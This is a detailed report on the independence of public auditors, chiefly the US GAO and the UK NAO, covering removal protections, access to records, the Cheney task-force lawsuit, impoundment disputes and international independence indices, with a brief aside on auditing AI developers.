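In 1986 the Court could have resolved the conflict by striking down the removal clause instead. Both houses of Congress had asked it to do so if one of the two provisions had to go, and Justice Harry Blackmun, the other dissenter, agreed with them. He saw no sense in disabling a major law to preserve a power that Congress hadn't used in 65 years. Burger refused, partly because a Comptroller General whom Congress couldn't remove might come under the president's control.

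So the Comptroller General kept his protection from the president but lost the new power. In the US, an auditor whom Congress can remove without impeachment may investigate and report but may not execute the law. *Buckley v. Valeo* had already put a similar limit on officials whom Congress appoints.

The line between reporting and executing is less clear. Burger mentioned several powers that the Comptroller General already had but didn't rule on them. They included suing over impounded money, imposing penalties under an energy law and deciding complaints from companies that had lost bids for federal contracts. Blackmun pointed out that Burger's test would also seem to cover some of the office's original duties from 1921, such as settling claims by and against the government. Stevens thought the decision needn't threaten such powers if they didn't involve making national policy.

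British law has no equivalent limit. Both Houses can remove the C&AG, and he still approves the issue of money from the Exchequer. Under Burger's test, that approval would probably count as executing the law.

### Officials the president can fire

Since June 2026, Congress mostly cannot give the enforcement powers to somebody else and protect that person from removal by the president. The Supreme Court's *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026) concerned the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection and competition law. By statute, the president could remove its commissioners only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance, which are also among the causes for removing the Comptroller General. In March 2025 President Trump fired the two Democratic commissioners, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. He claimed none of these causes and told them that keeping them on would be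 inconsistent with his administration's priorities.

The Court ruled for the president, six to three. Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives all executive power to the president, so officials who use it are using his power and he must be able to fire them. The FTC used that power when it made binding rules, decided cases against companies and sued them. The Court overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, a 1935 decision that had let Congress protect FTC commissioners.

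Justice Sonia Sotomayor objected that the Constitution doesn't mention removal and that the ruling upset more than a century of practice, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026). The Service concluded that the president could now probably dismiss members of dozens of similar agencies at will. On the same day, the Court made an exception for the Federal Reserve, the central bank, because of its distinct history.

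*Slaughter* is fairly reassuring for an auditor who only audits. Roberts wrote that Congress may create independent agencies to help it with its own functions, and he distinguished investigating and informing, which make up most of the GAO's work, from suing.

The ruling is much worse for the GAO's power to sue over impounded money. Roberts described the power to decide when to sue as central to executive authority and wrote that Congress may not separate it from the executive branch. If the GAO sues over impoundment, the administration can now argue that the Comptroller General is exercising the president's power without answering to him.

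The two cases also ended with opposite remedies. *Bowsher* took a power away from the Comptroller General but left his job protection in place, while *Slaughter* removed the FTC commissioners' protection and left the agency's powers alone. The *Bowsher* remedy seems more likely for the GAO, since Congress has always treated the office as part of the legislative branch. If a court chose the *Slaughter* remedy instead, the president could fire the Comptroller General, who audits the executive branch. Holding a power it rarely uses could therefore put the GAO's independence at risk, and giving that power to somebody else would be safer.

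Congress would face the same choice if it created a public auditor for AI developers. If Congress could remove the auditor, she could probably inspect a developer's systems and publish what she found, but not fine the developer or order it to stop a training run. An agency with those powers would need a head whom the president could fire, which would be a serious problem if the developer were a government project or had allies in the White House. Separating the auditor from the enforcer looks like the better option under current law.

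Inspectors general do work that overlaps heavily with the GAO's, but they belong to the executive branch, which leaves them exposed to removal. President Trump began dismissing them in January 2025 and had fired or demoted at least 20 by November, according to Colorado Politics' *Senate and Trump on a collision course* (2025). He also fired the heads of the Office of Government Ethics and the Office of Special Counsel, which set policies meant to curb misconduct by federal officials.

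Dodaro kept his job during those months, but the White House tried to place a team from its cost-cutting project, the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), inside the GAO. The GAO refused in a letter, saying it belonged to the legislative branch and was not subject to DOGE or executive orders.

This is probably the closest we will get to a direct comparison of the removal rules, with the same president and similar work. The comparison is imperfect because Dodaro's term was nearly over, so the White House could wait, and it had already shown it would fire officials protected by statute. But firing Dodaro early would have required Congress to pass a resolution, while firing an inspector general required only a letter from the White House.

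### Who decides whether there is a cause?

Democrats are already discussing how to remove a Comptroller General who hasn't taken office. Talking Points Memo reports that Bobby Kogan, who works on budget policy at the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, has argued that Democrats could remove Eric Ueland in 2029 if they then held the presidency and both houses of Congress. The New Republic's *Trump Is Sneaking One of His Cronies Into a Critical Post* quotes an earlier statement in which Kogan wrote that Ueland should be removed if Republicans "rammed" his nomination through on a partisan basis.

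A partisan confirmation isn't one of the five causes for removal in section 703, so Democrats would have to point to something Ueland had done in office, or to his incapacity. Refusing an evaluation requested by a committee with jurisdiction would look a lot like neglect of duty, because the law requires him to carry it out. If he did the evaluation but reached conclusions that suited the administration, it would be much harder to find a cause. The list therefore protects a biased Comptroller General who follows procedure carefully, just as it protects an honest one with unpopular views.

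Congress would first judge whether a cause existed. White assumed that a court could then check whether Congress had held the hearing and whether its finding was arbitrary. Burger wasn't sure that the list ruled out other causes. His doubt seems weak, because section 703 allows removal by joint resolution "only for" the five listed causes. The 1921 wording was more emphatic and ended with "for no other cause and in no other manner". Congress dropped those words in 1982 as surplus, not to allow more causes.

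Courts sometimes enforce this kind of rule against a president. In the Federal Reserve case, the Supreme Court found that the administration had failed to let a board member argue her case when Trump fired her for cause (Bomboy, 2026, *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*). It is much less certain whether courts would question a joint resolution passed by both houses and signed by the president, and nobody has tested it.

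A court might also rule too late to help an auditor, long after the audits that got her fired. Slaughter lost her job in March 2025 and didn't get a final answer until June 2026. A lower court had ordered her reinstatement, but the Supreme Court put that order on hold while it considered the case. William Humphrey, the commissioner in the 1935 case, died soon after his dismissal, and his executor sued for his back pay and won.

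Congress can also get around the list, because a joint resolution that the president signs is a law, and one law can change another. White argued that a resolution which ignored the five causes wouldn't repeal them by implication. But Congress could repeal them openly and then remove the Comptroller General, or abolish his post and create a new one. Congress might face a constitutional challenge, but section 703 couldn't stop it. When one party controls the presidency and Congress, the list mostly makes a political removal more embarrassing and gives wavering members a respectable reason to vote no.

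Kogan is therefore probably right that a Democratic government could remove Ueland, provided it had 60 votes in the Senate or was willing to do without them. But if Democrats removed him because of how he was confirmed, Republicans would have a precedent for removing his successor. A 15-year term might then last only until one party next controlled the presidency and both houses of Congress, which happens often. Bill Clinton, Barack Obama, Joe Biden and Donald Trump (twice) all took office with their party in control of both houses. Of these, only Obama ever had 60 senators on his side, and only for a few months.

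The GAO's best protection against a united government is a Senate practice that has nothing to do with auditing and that the Senate could drop. It would be safer to write a high threshold into the removal rule, such as two-thirds of the outside body's members, and to give the auditee no part in the decision. Wilson's objection might prevent Congress from leaving the president out, but an outside body that isn't a legislature wouldn't have that problem. The outside body could also ask a separate group, such as a panel of retired judges, to decide whether a listed cause exists before anyone votes. The high threshold would also make it harder to remove a bad auditor, though a finding of serious misconduct by such a panel should persuade most of the members who were defending her out of loyalty.

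## Getting records, publishing findings and getting them acted on

An auditor whom nobody can fire still gets most of her evidence from the organization she audits. FedScoop reports that refusals to cooperate with GAO audits are common across the Trump administration. Senator Peters complained of one such refusal by the White House budget office. The US and the UK both give their auditors a legal right to records, but little power to make anyone act on their findings.

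### How the GAO gets a withheld record

Under the U.S. Code's *Availability of information and inspection of records*, which is section 716 of Title 31, federal agencies must give the Comptroller General the information he requires about their work and finances. If an agency doesn't produce a record within a reasonable time, he can take three steps:

1. He writes to the head of the agency, stating his legal authority and why he wants the record. The agency head has 20 days to reply and must describe anything she is withholding and give her reasons.
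2. If he still can't inspect the record, he may report the refusal to the president, the White House budget director, the attorney general, the agency head and Congress.
3. After another 20 days, he may sue the agency head in the federal district court in Washington. The court can punish anyone who disobeys its order for contempt.

The Comptroller General can't sue for records about activities that the president has designated as foreign intelligence or counterintelligence, or for records that a statute specifically exempts. The president or the budget director can block other suits by signing a certificate within 20 days of the report in step 2. The certificate must state that freedom-of-information law would let the agency withhold the record, as it does for many internal deliberations and law-enforcement files, and that disclosure could reasonably be expected to substantially impair the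 government's operations.

Neither official can delegate the certificate, and it must include a complete explanation, so it is awkward to use for hiding something trivial. But under section 716 the budget director can certify records of his own office, which is among the most hostile of the offices the GAO audits.

Agencies can't easily object that the GAO might leak their records. It must keep an agency's records as confidential as the agency itself must, and its staff face the same penalties as the agency's staff for unauthorised disclosure.

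Congress gave the GAO the right to sue in 1980. The GAO didn't use it for two decades, but the threat of a lawsuit seems to have worked. The Congressional Research Service's *Walker v. Cheney* describes a dispute over how the government approved United Nations peacekeeping operations. In November 2000 the GAO sent formal demands to the State Department, the Defense Department and the National Security Council. The State Department refused but then negotiated reasonable access. The Defense Department reached an agreement after the GAO filed its report. The National Security Council kept resisting, and the budget director signed a certificate that blocked a lawsuit.

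### The NAO's right of access

In Britain, the C&AG's rights to see records come from two Acts. For financial audits, the Government Resources and Accounts Act 2000 lets him see the documents relating to a department's accounts at all reasonable times. For value-for-money work, section 8 of the National Audit Act 1983 lets him see the documents he reasonably requires and demand explanations from whoever holds them. The 1983 right covers only documents that the body under examination holds or controls. A 2003 order extended the financial-audit right to some documents held by outsiders, such as contractors and grant recipients.

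Neither Act lets a minister block access by signing a certificate, but neither sets a timetable like the American one or gives the C&AG a special right to sue. If a department refused him a document, he could presumably ask a court to review the refusal, but telling the Public Accounts Committee would be quicker, and it could question the department's top civil servant in public. The British right therefore depends on the committee being willing to pursue a refusal, unlike the American one, which depends on the courts being willing to hear the case.

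### The vice president's energy meetings

In January 2001 President George W. Bush set up a task force under Vice President Dick Cheney to develop a national energy policy. Two senior House Democrats, John Dingell and Henry Waxman, understood that it had held private meetings with outsiders, including political donors. In April they asked the GAO to find out who had attended.

The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Walker v. Cheney* sets out what followed. In July David Walker, then Comptroller General, formally demanded:

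- the names of everyone at the task force's nine meetings
- details of the meetings that Cheney and the staff had held with outsiders, including minutes and notes
- an explanation of how they had decided whom to invite
- records of what the task force had cost

Walker soon dropped his requests for the minutes, the notes and anything the outsiders had presented. His remaining requests were mostly about who had met whom, when and why, not what advice they gave.

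Cheney's office gave the GAO some expense records and later the names of six staff members. The GAO said the records didn't explain what the money was for. Cheney's office argued that the GAO had no authority to investigate the task force and that the inquiry would interfere unconstitutionally with the executive. Walker replied that the GAO may investigate all matters related to the use of public money, and the task force had used some, if only on phone calls and salaries.

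Walker filed his report in August. Bush or his budget director might have ended the matter by signing a certificate, but neither did so in time. Walker delayed suing after the attacks of 11 September, then filed suit on 22 February 2002, the first time a Comptroller General had gone to court for an executive record.

In December Judge John Bates dismissed the case without deciding whether the GAO was entitled to the records. He ruled that Walker lacked standing, which means that he had not suffered the kind of concrete injury that lets someone bring a case in a federal court. Bates reasoned as follows:

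- Walker had lost nothing personally, since his interest in the records was entirely official.
- He was acting as an agent of Congress, so any official injury belonged to Congress and not to him.
- The injury to Congress was too vague. It had lost some information that might help with legislation and oversight, and this affected all its members equally.
- Neither house, and no committee, had subpoenaed the records or authorised the lawsuit. A general law from 1980 didn't show that the current Congress wanted a court to settle this particular dispute.

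The main precedent was *Raines v. Byrd* (1997), in which the Supreme Court refused to let six members of Congress challenge a law that allowed the president to cancel individual items of spending. The GAO (2003) objected in a press statement that those members had wanted to overturn a law, while Walker wanted to carry one out. This objection is good because Congress had given Walker a right to records and told him to sue for them, whereas the members had lost a vote and asked a judge to reverse it.

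The GAO also accused Bates of a factual error. It said four senators who had urged Walker to continue were acting on behalf of the committees or subcommittees they chaired. Bates had noticed that they didn't sign their letter as chairs or use committee letterhead. If the outcome of the lawsuit depended on that, the GAO could have avoided the problem by asking the senators to sign as chairs on committee letterhead.

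The more serious difficulty is that Walker's link to Congress, which kept the president from firing him, worked against him in court because it made him merely an agent of Congress, with no injury of his own.

### Why Walker didn't appeal

On 7 February 2003 the GAO announced that it would not appeal, saying an appeal would be expensive and take several years, and that private litigants were already seeking much of the same information. It also argued that the ruling applied only to the unusual facts of this case and left its audit rights intact. The Justice Department welcomed the end of the suit, which it said would have interfered with the president's ability to form policy (Comstock 2003).

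The press statement did not mention threats to cut the GAO's budget. The Hill's *GOP Threats Halt GAO Cheney Suit* cited unnamed sources who said that Senator Ted Stevens, who chaired the Appropriations Committee, had warned Walker to drop the suit or face cuts to the GAO's budget, which was about $440 million. Walker denied that Stevens had threatened him, but said that several other lawmakers had made such threats over the past year and that the threats were one factor in his decision. Most of the members of Congress he consulted had also urged him not to continue.

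This is probably the best evidence that a budget threat can change what an auditor does. Walker had more than ten years of his term left and would get a strong pension if he finished it. He also thought the court was wrong, but he still took the threats into account, even though nobody had carried them out.

The GAO also tightened its policy so that it would sue for records in future only with a statement of support from at least one full committee with jurisdiction. Waxman (2003) attacked this change on the House floor in *Cheney Task Force Records and GAO Authority*. The majority party controls every committee, so when one party held both the White House and Congress, the GAO would need permission from the president's own party to sue. Walker said he could ask a committee for a subpoena if the executive withheld information, but the same majority would decide whether to issue it.

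Lawyers at the Congressional Research Service were unsure how much damage the ruling had done. They thought the GAO would lose little if the ruling covered only presidents and vice presidents, because most of its work concerns agencies. If the ruling covered agencies too, the GAO's right to sue the executive could become worthless, and agencies would have less reason to negotiate.

### What the 2017 law changed

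Congress responded to Bates in January 2017 with the *GAO Access and Oversight Act of 2017*, which added a paragraph to section 716 expressly authorising the Comptroller General to sue for records. The Act also requires courts to treat that authorisation as still in force until Congress repeals it. A judge can therefore no longer object that an old law doesn't show what the current Congress wants.

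The Act also gave the GAO access to the National Directory of New Hires, a database of wages and employment that helps auditors find people who receive benefits they don't qualify for. The House had approved an earlier version by 404 votes to 0. During the debate, the Democratic representative William Lacy Clay said the bill would explicitly give the GAO standing to sue (Congressional Record, 2017).

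This was probably too optimistic. Congress can authorise a lawsuit, but it can't waive the Constitution's requirement of a concrete injury. The 2017 Act answers only the last of Bates's four points. The GAO has a better argument than before, because Congress has twice given the Comptroller General a right to specific records, and being refused them looks like an injury to his office. But the GAO doesn't seem to have sued an agency for records since 2002, so agencies may not take the threat of a lawsuit very seriously.

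### Records held by private companies

Section 716 lets the Comptroller General subpoena companies, but not agencies, and ask a court to enforce the subpoena. According to the Congressional Research Service, *Walker v. Cheney* probably doesn't weaken this power, because a dispute with a company isn't a dispute between branches of government.

The GAO can subpoena a company's records only if it already has a right to see them, either by law or because the company agreed. For government contractors, this right usually comes from a clause that Congress requires in many negotiated federal contracts.

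In *Bowsher v. Merck* (1983), the Supreme Court narrowly read the clause giving the GAO access to records that directly pertained to a government contract. The GAO was studying drug prices and wanted the records behind several fixed-price contracts for medicines that Merck had sold to the government. The Court held that the clause covered records of direct costs, such as manufacturing and delivery, but not records of research, marketing or general administration costs, unless Merck had charged those costs to the particular contract.

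The excluded records are the most informative ones for a drug company, since making a pill often costs little compared with discovering it. The same would be true of an AI developer that sold the government access to a model at a fixed price. The GAO could probably check what it cost to run the model for that customer, but not how the company had trained or tested it.

Congress can write broader rules, and did so during the Covid-19 pandemic. A provision in the notes to the U.S. Code's *General Duties and Powers* let the GAO copy private organisations' records, interview their staff and inspect their facilities. It applied only to organisations that were involved in the government's pandemic effort or received federal assistance.

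In Britain, section 25 of the Government Resources and Accounts Act 2000 lets the Treasury order the C&AG to audit a body, including a company, that does public work or gets most of its money from the public. Since HM Treasury's 2011 Act, an order that covers only companies takes effect unless either House of Parliament votes to annul it. The C&AG then examines the whole company's accounts himself, without having to rely on a contract clause.

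Section 25 leaves the choice of companies to the Treasury, which the C&AG audits. It also wouldn't cover a privately funded AI developer that did no public work, however dangerous its products were. In both countries, the auditor's right to enter a company depends mostly on public money or public functions, and Congress or Parliament would have to pass a new law to base it on risk instead.

### Executive Order 14438

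On 20 November 2026, less than three weeks after Democrats won both houses of Congress, President Trump signed an order about what contractors may tell legislators. Mayer Brown's *President Trump Orders Federal Contractors To Route Congressional Requests Through The White* (2026) House describes its main requirements:

- A contractor must immediately tell the White House and its contracting agency about any congressional request concerning its communications or work with the executive branch. This includes requests that had already arrived before the order.
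- It must follow instructions to withhold communications that the White House or the agency considers protected by executive privilege, the president's qualified right to keep some deliberations confidential.
- Agencies must consider penalties for contractors that disobey. They can end a contract or bar the company from future ones.

The order also covers subcontractors, and it applies to tens of thousands of businesses, according to AP's *Trump orders federal contractors to check with White House before responding to Congress*.

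The order doesn't define "congressional request", and lawyers aren't sure whether a request from the GAO counts as one. MeriTalk reports that the law firm Arnold & Porter raised the question three days after Trump signed the order. The budget office, which the GAO audits, has to write guidance that may settle it.

The argument for including the GAO is that it belongs to the legislative branch, as the White House often points out. But the GAO's access rests on statutes and on clauses in the contracts themselves. An executive order can't repeal a statute, and this one requires agencies to act consistently with the law.

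The second argument seems stronger on withholding records than on notifying the White House. A contractor would probably breach its contract if it refused the GAO a record covered by the contract's access clause. But it could tell the White House about the GAO's request without breaching the contract, and an administration that knows what an auditor is looking for can prepare. If the order covers the GAO, the notification rule may matter more than the withholding rule.

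The withholding rule is also narrower than some of the criticism suggests. It applies to communications that officials consider privileged, so the invoices and cost records that the GAO most often wants from a contractor should usually remain available. Delay is the bigger risk, because the order sets no deadline for the executive's review. A contractor that depends on federal work would have good reason to hand over nothing until the White House replied.

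The administration argues that agencies would stop sharing sensitive matters with contractors if Congress could obtain them, as quoted in FedScoop's *Government contractors must alert White House of congressional requests, order says*. The argument has some merit, since it would be odd for a document that is privileged in an agency's files to lose that protection because a contractor has a copy. But the order lets the executive decide for itself what is privileged and punish a company that disagrees.

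Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law specialist at George Washington University, told FedScoop that the order is clearly unconstitutional. Representative Jamie Raskin said it had no more force than an office memo. But Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Places Federal Contractors Between Congress And The Executive Branch* (2026) points out that a White House instruction doesn't cancel a congressional subpoena, so a contractor that obeys one side may still face penalties from the other. National Law Review (2026) predicts that the courts will eventually have to resolve the conflict.

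### Agreeing the facts before publication

Both auditors show a draft to the auditee before they publish. This catches mistakes, but it also lets the auditee argue for softer wording or stall.

American law limits how far an agency can delay or influence a GAO report by commenting on a draft. Under section 718 of Title 31, the GAO can give an agency more than 30 days to comment only if the agency shows that the extra time is necessary and likely to make the report more accurate. If the agency doesn't reply in time, the GAO cannot delay the report. The final version must identify any significant change to a finding or recommendation that resulted from the agency's comments, and explain why the GAO made it.

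British practice goes further towards consensus. Before publishing a value-for-money report, the NAO tries to agree the facts with the department. The department's accounting officer, usually its most senior civil servant, has to confirm that the report presents them fairly. The C&AG still decides what to conclude from the facts.

When the Public Accounts Committee questions the accounting officer, she can't easily dispute the figures, because she has already accepted them. The MPs can spend the hearing asking why things went badly.

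The drawback of agreeing facts with the department in Britain is weeks of private negotiation, in which the department has every reason to haggle. A tired audit team may drop a true but disputed sentence to get the report out. Readers can't tell when this has happened, whereas in America the GAO must disclose important changes to its draft. Britain could adopt that rule and still agree facts, and departments would then gain less from haggling.

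### Replies, hearings and recommendations

After a hearing, the Public Accounts Committee publishes its own report and recommendations. The government normally replies within two months in a Treasury Minute, which states whether it accepts each recommendation and, if so, when it expects to carry it out. Later progress reports show whether the government has done so. The committee can call the accounting officer back but can't order her to do anything.

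In the US, agency heads must by law tell Congress in writing what they have done about the GAO's recommendations. The 2017 Act required them to send these statements, which were due within 60 days of the report, to the GAO as well. A hearing takes place only if a committee wants one, and the executive can make it harder to arrange. On 16 November 2026 the White House counsel, Will Scharf, told agencies to get approval from his office and the White House's legislative affairs office before their employees agreed to testify.

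In the early 2020s, the GAO reported that agencies had implemented roughly three-quarters of its recommendations within four years. British governments have typically accepted around nine in ten of the Public Accounts Committee's recommendations. The NAO publishes a tracker showing whether departments have accepted and implemented the NAO's own recommendations.

Accepting a recommendation is only a promise to act on it, so these rates don't show that British departments are more obedient. The rates are also a poor measure of an auditor's influence in general, because "update the guidance" counts the same as "cancel the programme", and agencies are quicker to do the first. An office could raise its rate by avoiding difficult recommendations. The most useful figure would be the rate for recommendations that the auditee initially opposed, but neither office's headline figure shows this.

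### Impoundment, where findings met open resistance

Most auditees at least claim to take findings seriously, but the Trump administration's budget office has openly rejected the GAO's impoundment findings. That case is therefore a better test of what an auditor can achieve when an auditee is determined to ignore her.

In May 2025, the GAO issued the first finding of violation in the current series, concluding that the Department of Transportation had unlawfully withheld money that Congress had provided for electric-vehicle chargers. The department didn't release the money in response. A group of states had already sued, and in June a federal judge ordered the department to stop withholding the money from most of them. The GAO's opinion may have helped the states' case, but it had no legal force of its own.

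By December 2026 the GAO had made 12 such findings. To enforce one, the Comptroller General can file a statement with Congress explaining the facts, wait until Congress has been in session for 25 days, and then ask the federal district court in Washington to order the money's release.

A Comptroller General has used this power once, in 1975, over housing money that President Gerald Ford's administration had withheld. The administration released the money before the court ruled, so the case never established whether the power is constitutional.

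Administration officials argue that the Constitution lets a president spend less than Congress appropriates, and that the 1974 Act is invalid where it prevents this. They also describe many of the freezes as ordinary pauses to review a programme, which the Act permits.

For money that expires at the end of the fiscal year, they rely on the Act's text. The Act lets the president withhold funds for 45 days while Congress considers his proposal to cancel them, and it doesn't expressly forbid him to make the proposal in the last 45 days of the fiscal year. If he makes it then and Congress does nothing, the money expires. Critics call this a pocket rescission. The GAO answers that a procedure for asking Congress to cancel money can't have been meant as a way to cancel it without Congress. That seems right, because otherwise a president could cancel almost any yearly appropriation still unspent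 in mid-August.

International Business Times UK reports that Eric Ueland told senators the law on pocket rescissions was unclear and suggested that Congress or the courts clarify the president's power. A court can do that only if someone is allowed to bring a case.

In September 2025 the Supreme Court made this much less likely. Aid organisations had won an order requiring the administration to commit about $4 billion of foreign aid before the money expired at the end of the month. On 26 September the Court suspended that order. It thought the administration had shown that the Impoundment Control Act prevented the groups from suing under the Administrative Procedure Act, the law people normally use to challenge agency decisions. The Court stressed that this view was preliminary. Three justices dissented, and Justice Elena Kagan pointed out that the Impoundment Control Act disclaims any effect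 on other people's lawsuits over impoundments.

If the preliminary view becomes final, the Comptroller General may be the only person who can sue in many of these disputes. If *Trump v. Slaughter* turned out to bar him from suing too, the Impoundment Control Act would still bind the president, but in many cases nobody could ask a judge to enforce it.

The GAO had still not sued over any of its findings by early December 2026. There are several plausible reasons, and outsiders can't tell how much each one mattered:

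- The waiting period is too slow for a pocket rescission. A president who proposes one in late August needs to hold out for only about a month, and long recesses don't count towards the 25 days.
- The GAO might lose, because of either *Walker v. Cheney* or *Slaughter*, and the threat of a lawsuit would then be gone for good.
- Until September 2025, states and private groups were bringing cases of their own, so the GAO could let others take the risk.
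- The GAO's budget was under threat in the House, and Walker's experience in 2003 suggests that this could have mattered.

The GAO has good reason to be cautious about suing, since it might lose, but that reason gets weaker each time the executive ignores a finding. If nobody expects the GAO to sue, the threat of a lawsuit has little effect, so the GAO has less to lose by going to court. It would probably do best to sue over money that stays available for several years, because the administration couldn't win by waiting for the money to expire.

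Congress might prefer a penalty that doesn't need a lawsuit, such as freezing part of the budget office's own funding until it releases the money. *Bowsher v. Synar* probably prevents a GAO finding from triggering such a penalty automatically, so Congress would have to vote for it each time, and the president could veto it.

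## Checking whether the protections work in practice

Many clauses in audit laws, such as the GAO's power to sue over impounded money, look strong but may hardly affect what the executive does. Even if the law gives an auditor a secure post, a budget and access to records, she is independent in practice only if she can criticise the government and still have all three a year later.

Much of the difference comes from habits and relationships that are not written into law. *Strengthening the Independence of Supreme Audit Institutions* (OECD/IDI, 2026) includes a survey of 50 national audit offices, carried out with the INTOSAI Development Initiative (IDI), which supports such offices. Of the answers the offices gave about what strengthened their independence, 58 percent named informal factors and 42 percent named legal ones. These are only the offices' opinions, but Britain seems to fit the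 pattern, since custom protects the NAO's budget better than the law does.

### The eight principles of the Mexico Declaration

The usual standard for judging an audit office comes from the International Organization of Supreme Audit Institutions (INTOSAI), the worldwide association of national audit offices. Its 1977 Lima Declaration said these offices must be free from outside influence, and its 2007 *Mexico Declaration on SAI Independence* turned that into eight principles. Most describe what the law should provide, so for each one the table adds something an outsider could check.

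| Principle | What to check in practice |
|---|---|
| 1. An adequate legal framework that the country actually applies | Whether the government changes or sidesteps the audit law after a critical report |
| 2. Independent heads, with secure tenure and legal immunity for their normal duties | How recent heads left, and what they had just reported |
| 3. A broad mandate and full discretion | Which important subjects the office never examines |
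| 4. Unrestricted access to information | How long auditees take to hand over records |
| 5. The right and duty to report | Whether reports on sensitive programmes reach the legislature |
| 6. Freedom to decide the content and timing of reports, and to publish them | How long finished reports wait, especially before elections |
| 7. Effective follow-up of recommendations | What happened to the recommendations that auditees opposed |
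| 8. Financial and managerial autonomy, with enough people and money | The budget after inflation, and how many senior posts are empty |

The Declaration also has more detailed provisions under each principle, and when INTOSAI adopted them, it acknowledged that no audit office met them all. The GAO, for example, would have trouble meeting the third principle because Congress commissions nearly all of its work.

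### The World Bank's index

The World Bank's *Supreme Audit Institutions Independence Index* (2021) scored 118 countries on ten indicators. A country got 1 point for each indicator it fully met, 0.5 for each it partly met and 0 for each it did not meet. The Bank's country teams did the scoring between October 2019 and May 2021. They relied on documents, and on their own judgement where practice differed greatly from the rules.

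| Indicator | What full marks required | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Legal framework | Constitutional rules on the office and its head's term, removal and independence, which the country follows | 0.66 |
| Appointment | A transparent, objective choice of head | 0.58 |
| Financial autonomy | Freedom to propose a budget and spend it without special constraints | 0.49 |
| Types of audit | Financial, performance and compliance audits (which check whether officials followed the rules) | 0.73 |
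| Operational autonomy | Independence from the executive and legislature in running the office | 0.75 |
| Staffing autonomy | Control over staff, and power to hire outside experts | 0.50 |
| Mandate | Authority to audit all central government income and spending | 0.83 |
| Audit scope | Free choice of what to audit and how | 0.86 |
| Access to records | Unrestricted access, with some remedy for a refusal | 0.82 |
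| Reporting | A report to the legislature at least once a year, and publication | 0.80 |

The average total was 7.01. Only the Seychelles and South Africa scored 10, while 29 countries scored 5.5 or less. Offices scored highest on what the law allows them to audit and lowest on money and staff. Just 28 countries fully met the standard for financial autonomy, and 22 fully met the standard for staffing.

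Some individual scores are hard to believe. China and Russia each scored 9 or 9.5, which the Bank classes as "high" independence. Yet China's constitution puts its national audit office under the premier's leadership, so the office, unlike the GAO and NAO, doesn't answer to an outside body.

The Bank gives the ten indicators equal weight. A country might lose only a point or two for letting the executive dismiss the auditor at will, although that one fault could make the other nine indicators worthless. The scorers also work with the governments they were grading, which may have made them generous. The index is more useful for finding common weaknesses across many countries than for deciding whether to trust a particular office.

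Ghana shows that an independence score can differ greatly from what happens in practice. The country scored 8 or 8.5, which counts as "substantial" independence, and the Bank thanked its auditor-general, Daniel Domelevo, for reviewing the report. While the Bank was collecting its scores, Ghana's president ordered Domelevo out of his office.

### What audit offices report about themselves

The IDI surveys the audit offices themselves every three years. Its *Institutional Capacities* (2023) describes the latest survey, which 166 offices answered. The average score for independence, based on the Mexico principles, was 73 out of 100. Among offices that answered in both 2020 and 2023, the average fell by one point, the third decline in a row.

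Some of the answers behind the one-point fall changed much more. In 2017, 70 percent of offices had full access to the information they needed, according to OECD/IDI. By 2023, only 46 percent did. The average share of audit reports that offices published fell from 77 to 69 percent in three years.

The survey also found a gap between law and practice. Rules on appointing and protecting the head scored highest of any indicator, and the law protected the head against dismissal in 80 percent of offices. But 44 percent of offices said the executive had interfered with their budget, for instance by cutting it or paying it late, and 15 percent reported severe interference in choosing what to audit. Only a fifth submitted their budget directly to the legislature. In 74 percent of countries, the budget first went through the finance ministry, which is usually one of the main auditees.

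A country's self-reported score could rise after the government captures its auditor, because an audit head who is loyal to the government has no reason to report interference and may not experience any. Complaints also depend on auditors' willingness to report. From 2018 to 2025 the IDI opened 18 cases about threats to audit offices, nine of them in Europe, where survey results had improved. European auditors may be more willing to complain than auditors elsewhere.

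### Do better-designed audit offices produce better government?

If the design of an audit office matters, countries with better designs should have sounder finances or less corruption. Blume and Voigt (2011), in *Does organizational design of supreme audit institutions matter?*, tested this in up to 40 countries. They estimated whether differences in audit offices' independence, mandate, implementation record and organisational model affected fiscal policy, government effectiveness and corruption, and productivity.

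The data on audit offices came from an INTOSAI survey in the early 1990s and an OECD and World Bank survey in 2003. Blume and Voigt found no clear effect on any of the three groups of outcomes, except that people perceived more corruption in countries with the "court" model. In this model, used in France, Italy, Spain and much of Latin America, the audit office is part of the judicial system and rules on whether officials spent money lawfully.

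In the earlier version of the study, *Supreme Audit Institutions: Supremely Superfluous?*, Blume and Voigt (2007) argued that a larger sample probably wouldn't change the result, because the two surveys covered different sets of countries and most of the estimates were far from statistically significant. But with only 40 countries, other differences between them could easily hide a real but moderate effect, and two small surveys could both miss it. To show that audit design doesn't matter, Blume and Voigt would need estimates precise enough to rule out an effect worth having.

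Even a clear correlation wouldn't settle what caused what, for several reasons:

- Influence can run the other way. A corrupt government may weaken its auditor, or a corruption scandal may lead parliament to strengthen her.
- Something else may explain both. Countries with audit courts often share a legal tradition or a colonial history, which could affect corruption whatever their auditors do.
- A good auditor exposes wrongdoing, so people may think corruption is rising because she is doing her job.
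- Surveys mostly record formal rules. If two countries have the same law but only one obeys it, the data will treat different auditors as identical.

Audit laws also change too rarely for many before-and-after comparisons, a problem that Schelker's studies of American states shared. The IDI ran regressions on its own survey data but couldn't establish strong causal relationships either. The Gujarat experiment avoided these problems by randomly assigning auditors to factories, but researchers can't do the same with audit offices and countries.

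The lack of a clear effect could be because formal rules matter less than whether governments follow them, or because audit offices don't do much good. We can't tell from individual cases which explanation is right, but they do show how governments get around the rules.

### A Polish auditor whose own party couldn't remove him

The Sejm, the lower house of Poland's parliament, appoints the head of the Supreme Audit Office (NIK) for six years with the Senate's consent, according to NIK's text of *The Constitution of the Republic of Poland*. The Sejm can dismiss him early only on a few grounds, such as a criminal conviction, and prosecutors can't charge him unless the Sejm lifts his immunity.

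In August 2019 the ruling Law and Justice party (PiS) made Marian Banaś, who had just been finance minister, head of Poland's state audit office. It then emerged that the Central Anti-Corruption Bureau was investigating him, according to Notes from Poland's *Head of Polish state audit office holds press conference with far-right leader* (2023). PiS leaders wanted him to resign, but he refused, and they had no legal grounds to dismiss him.

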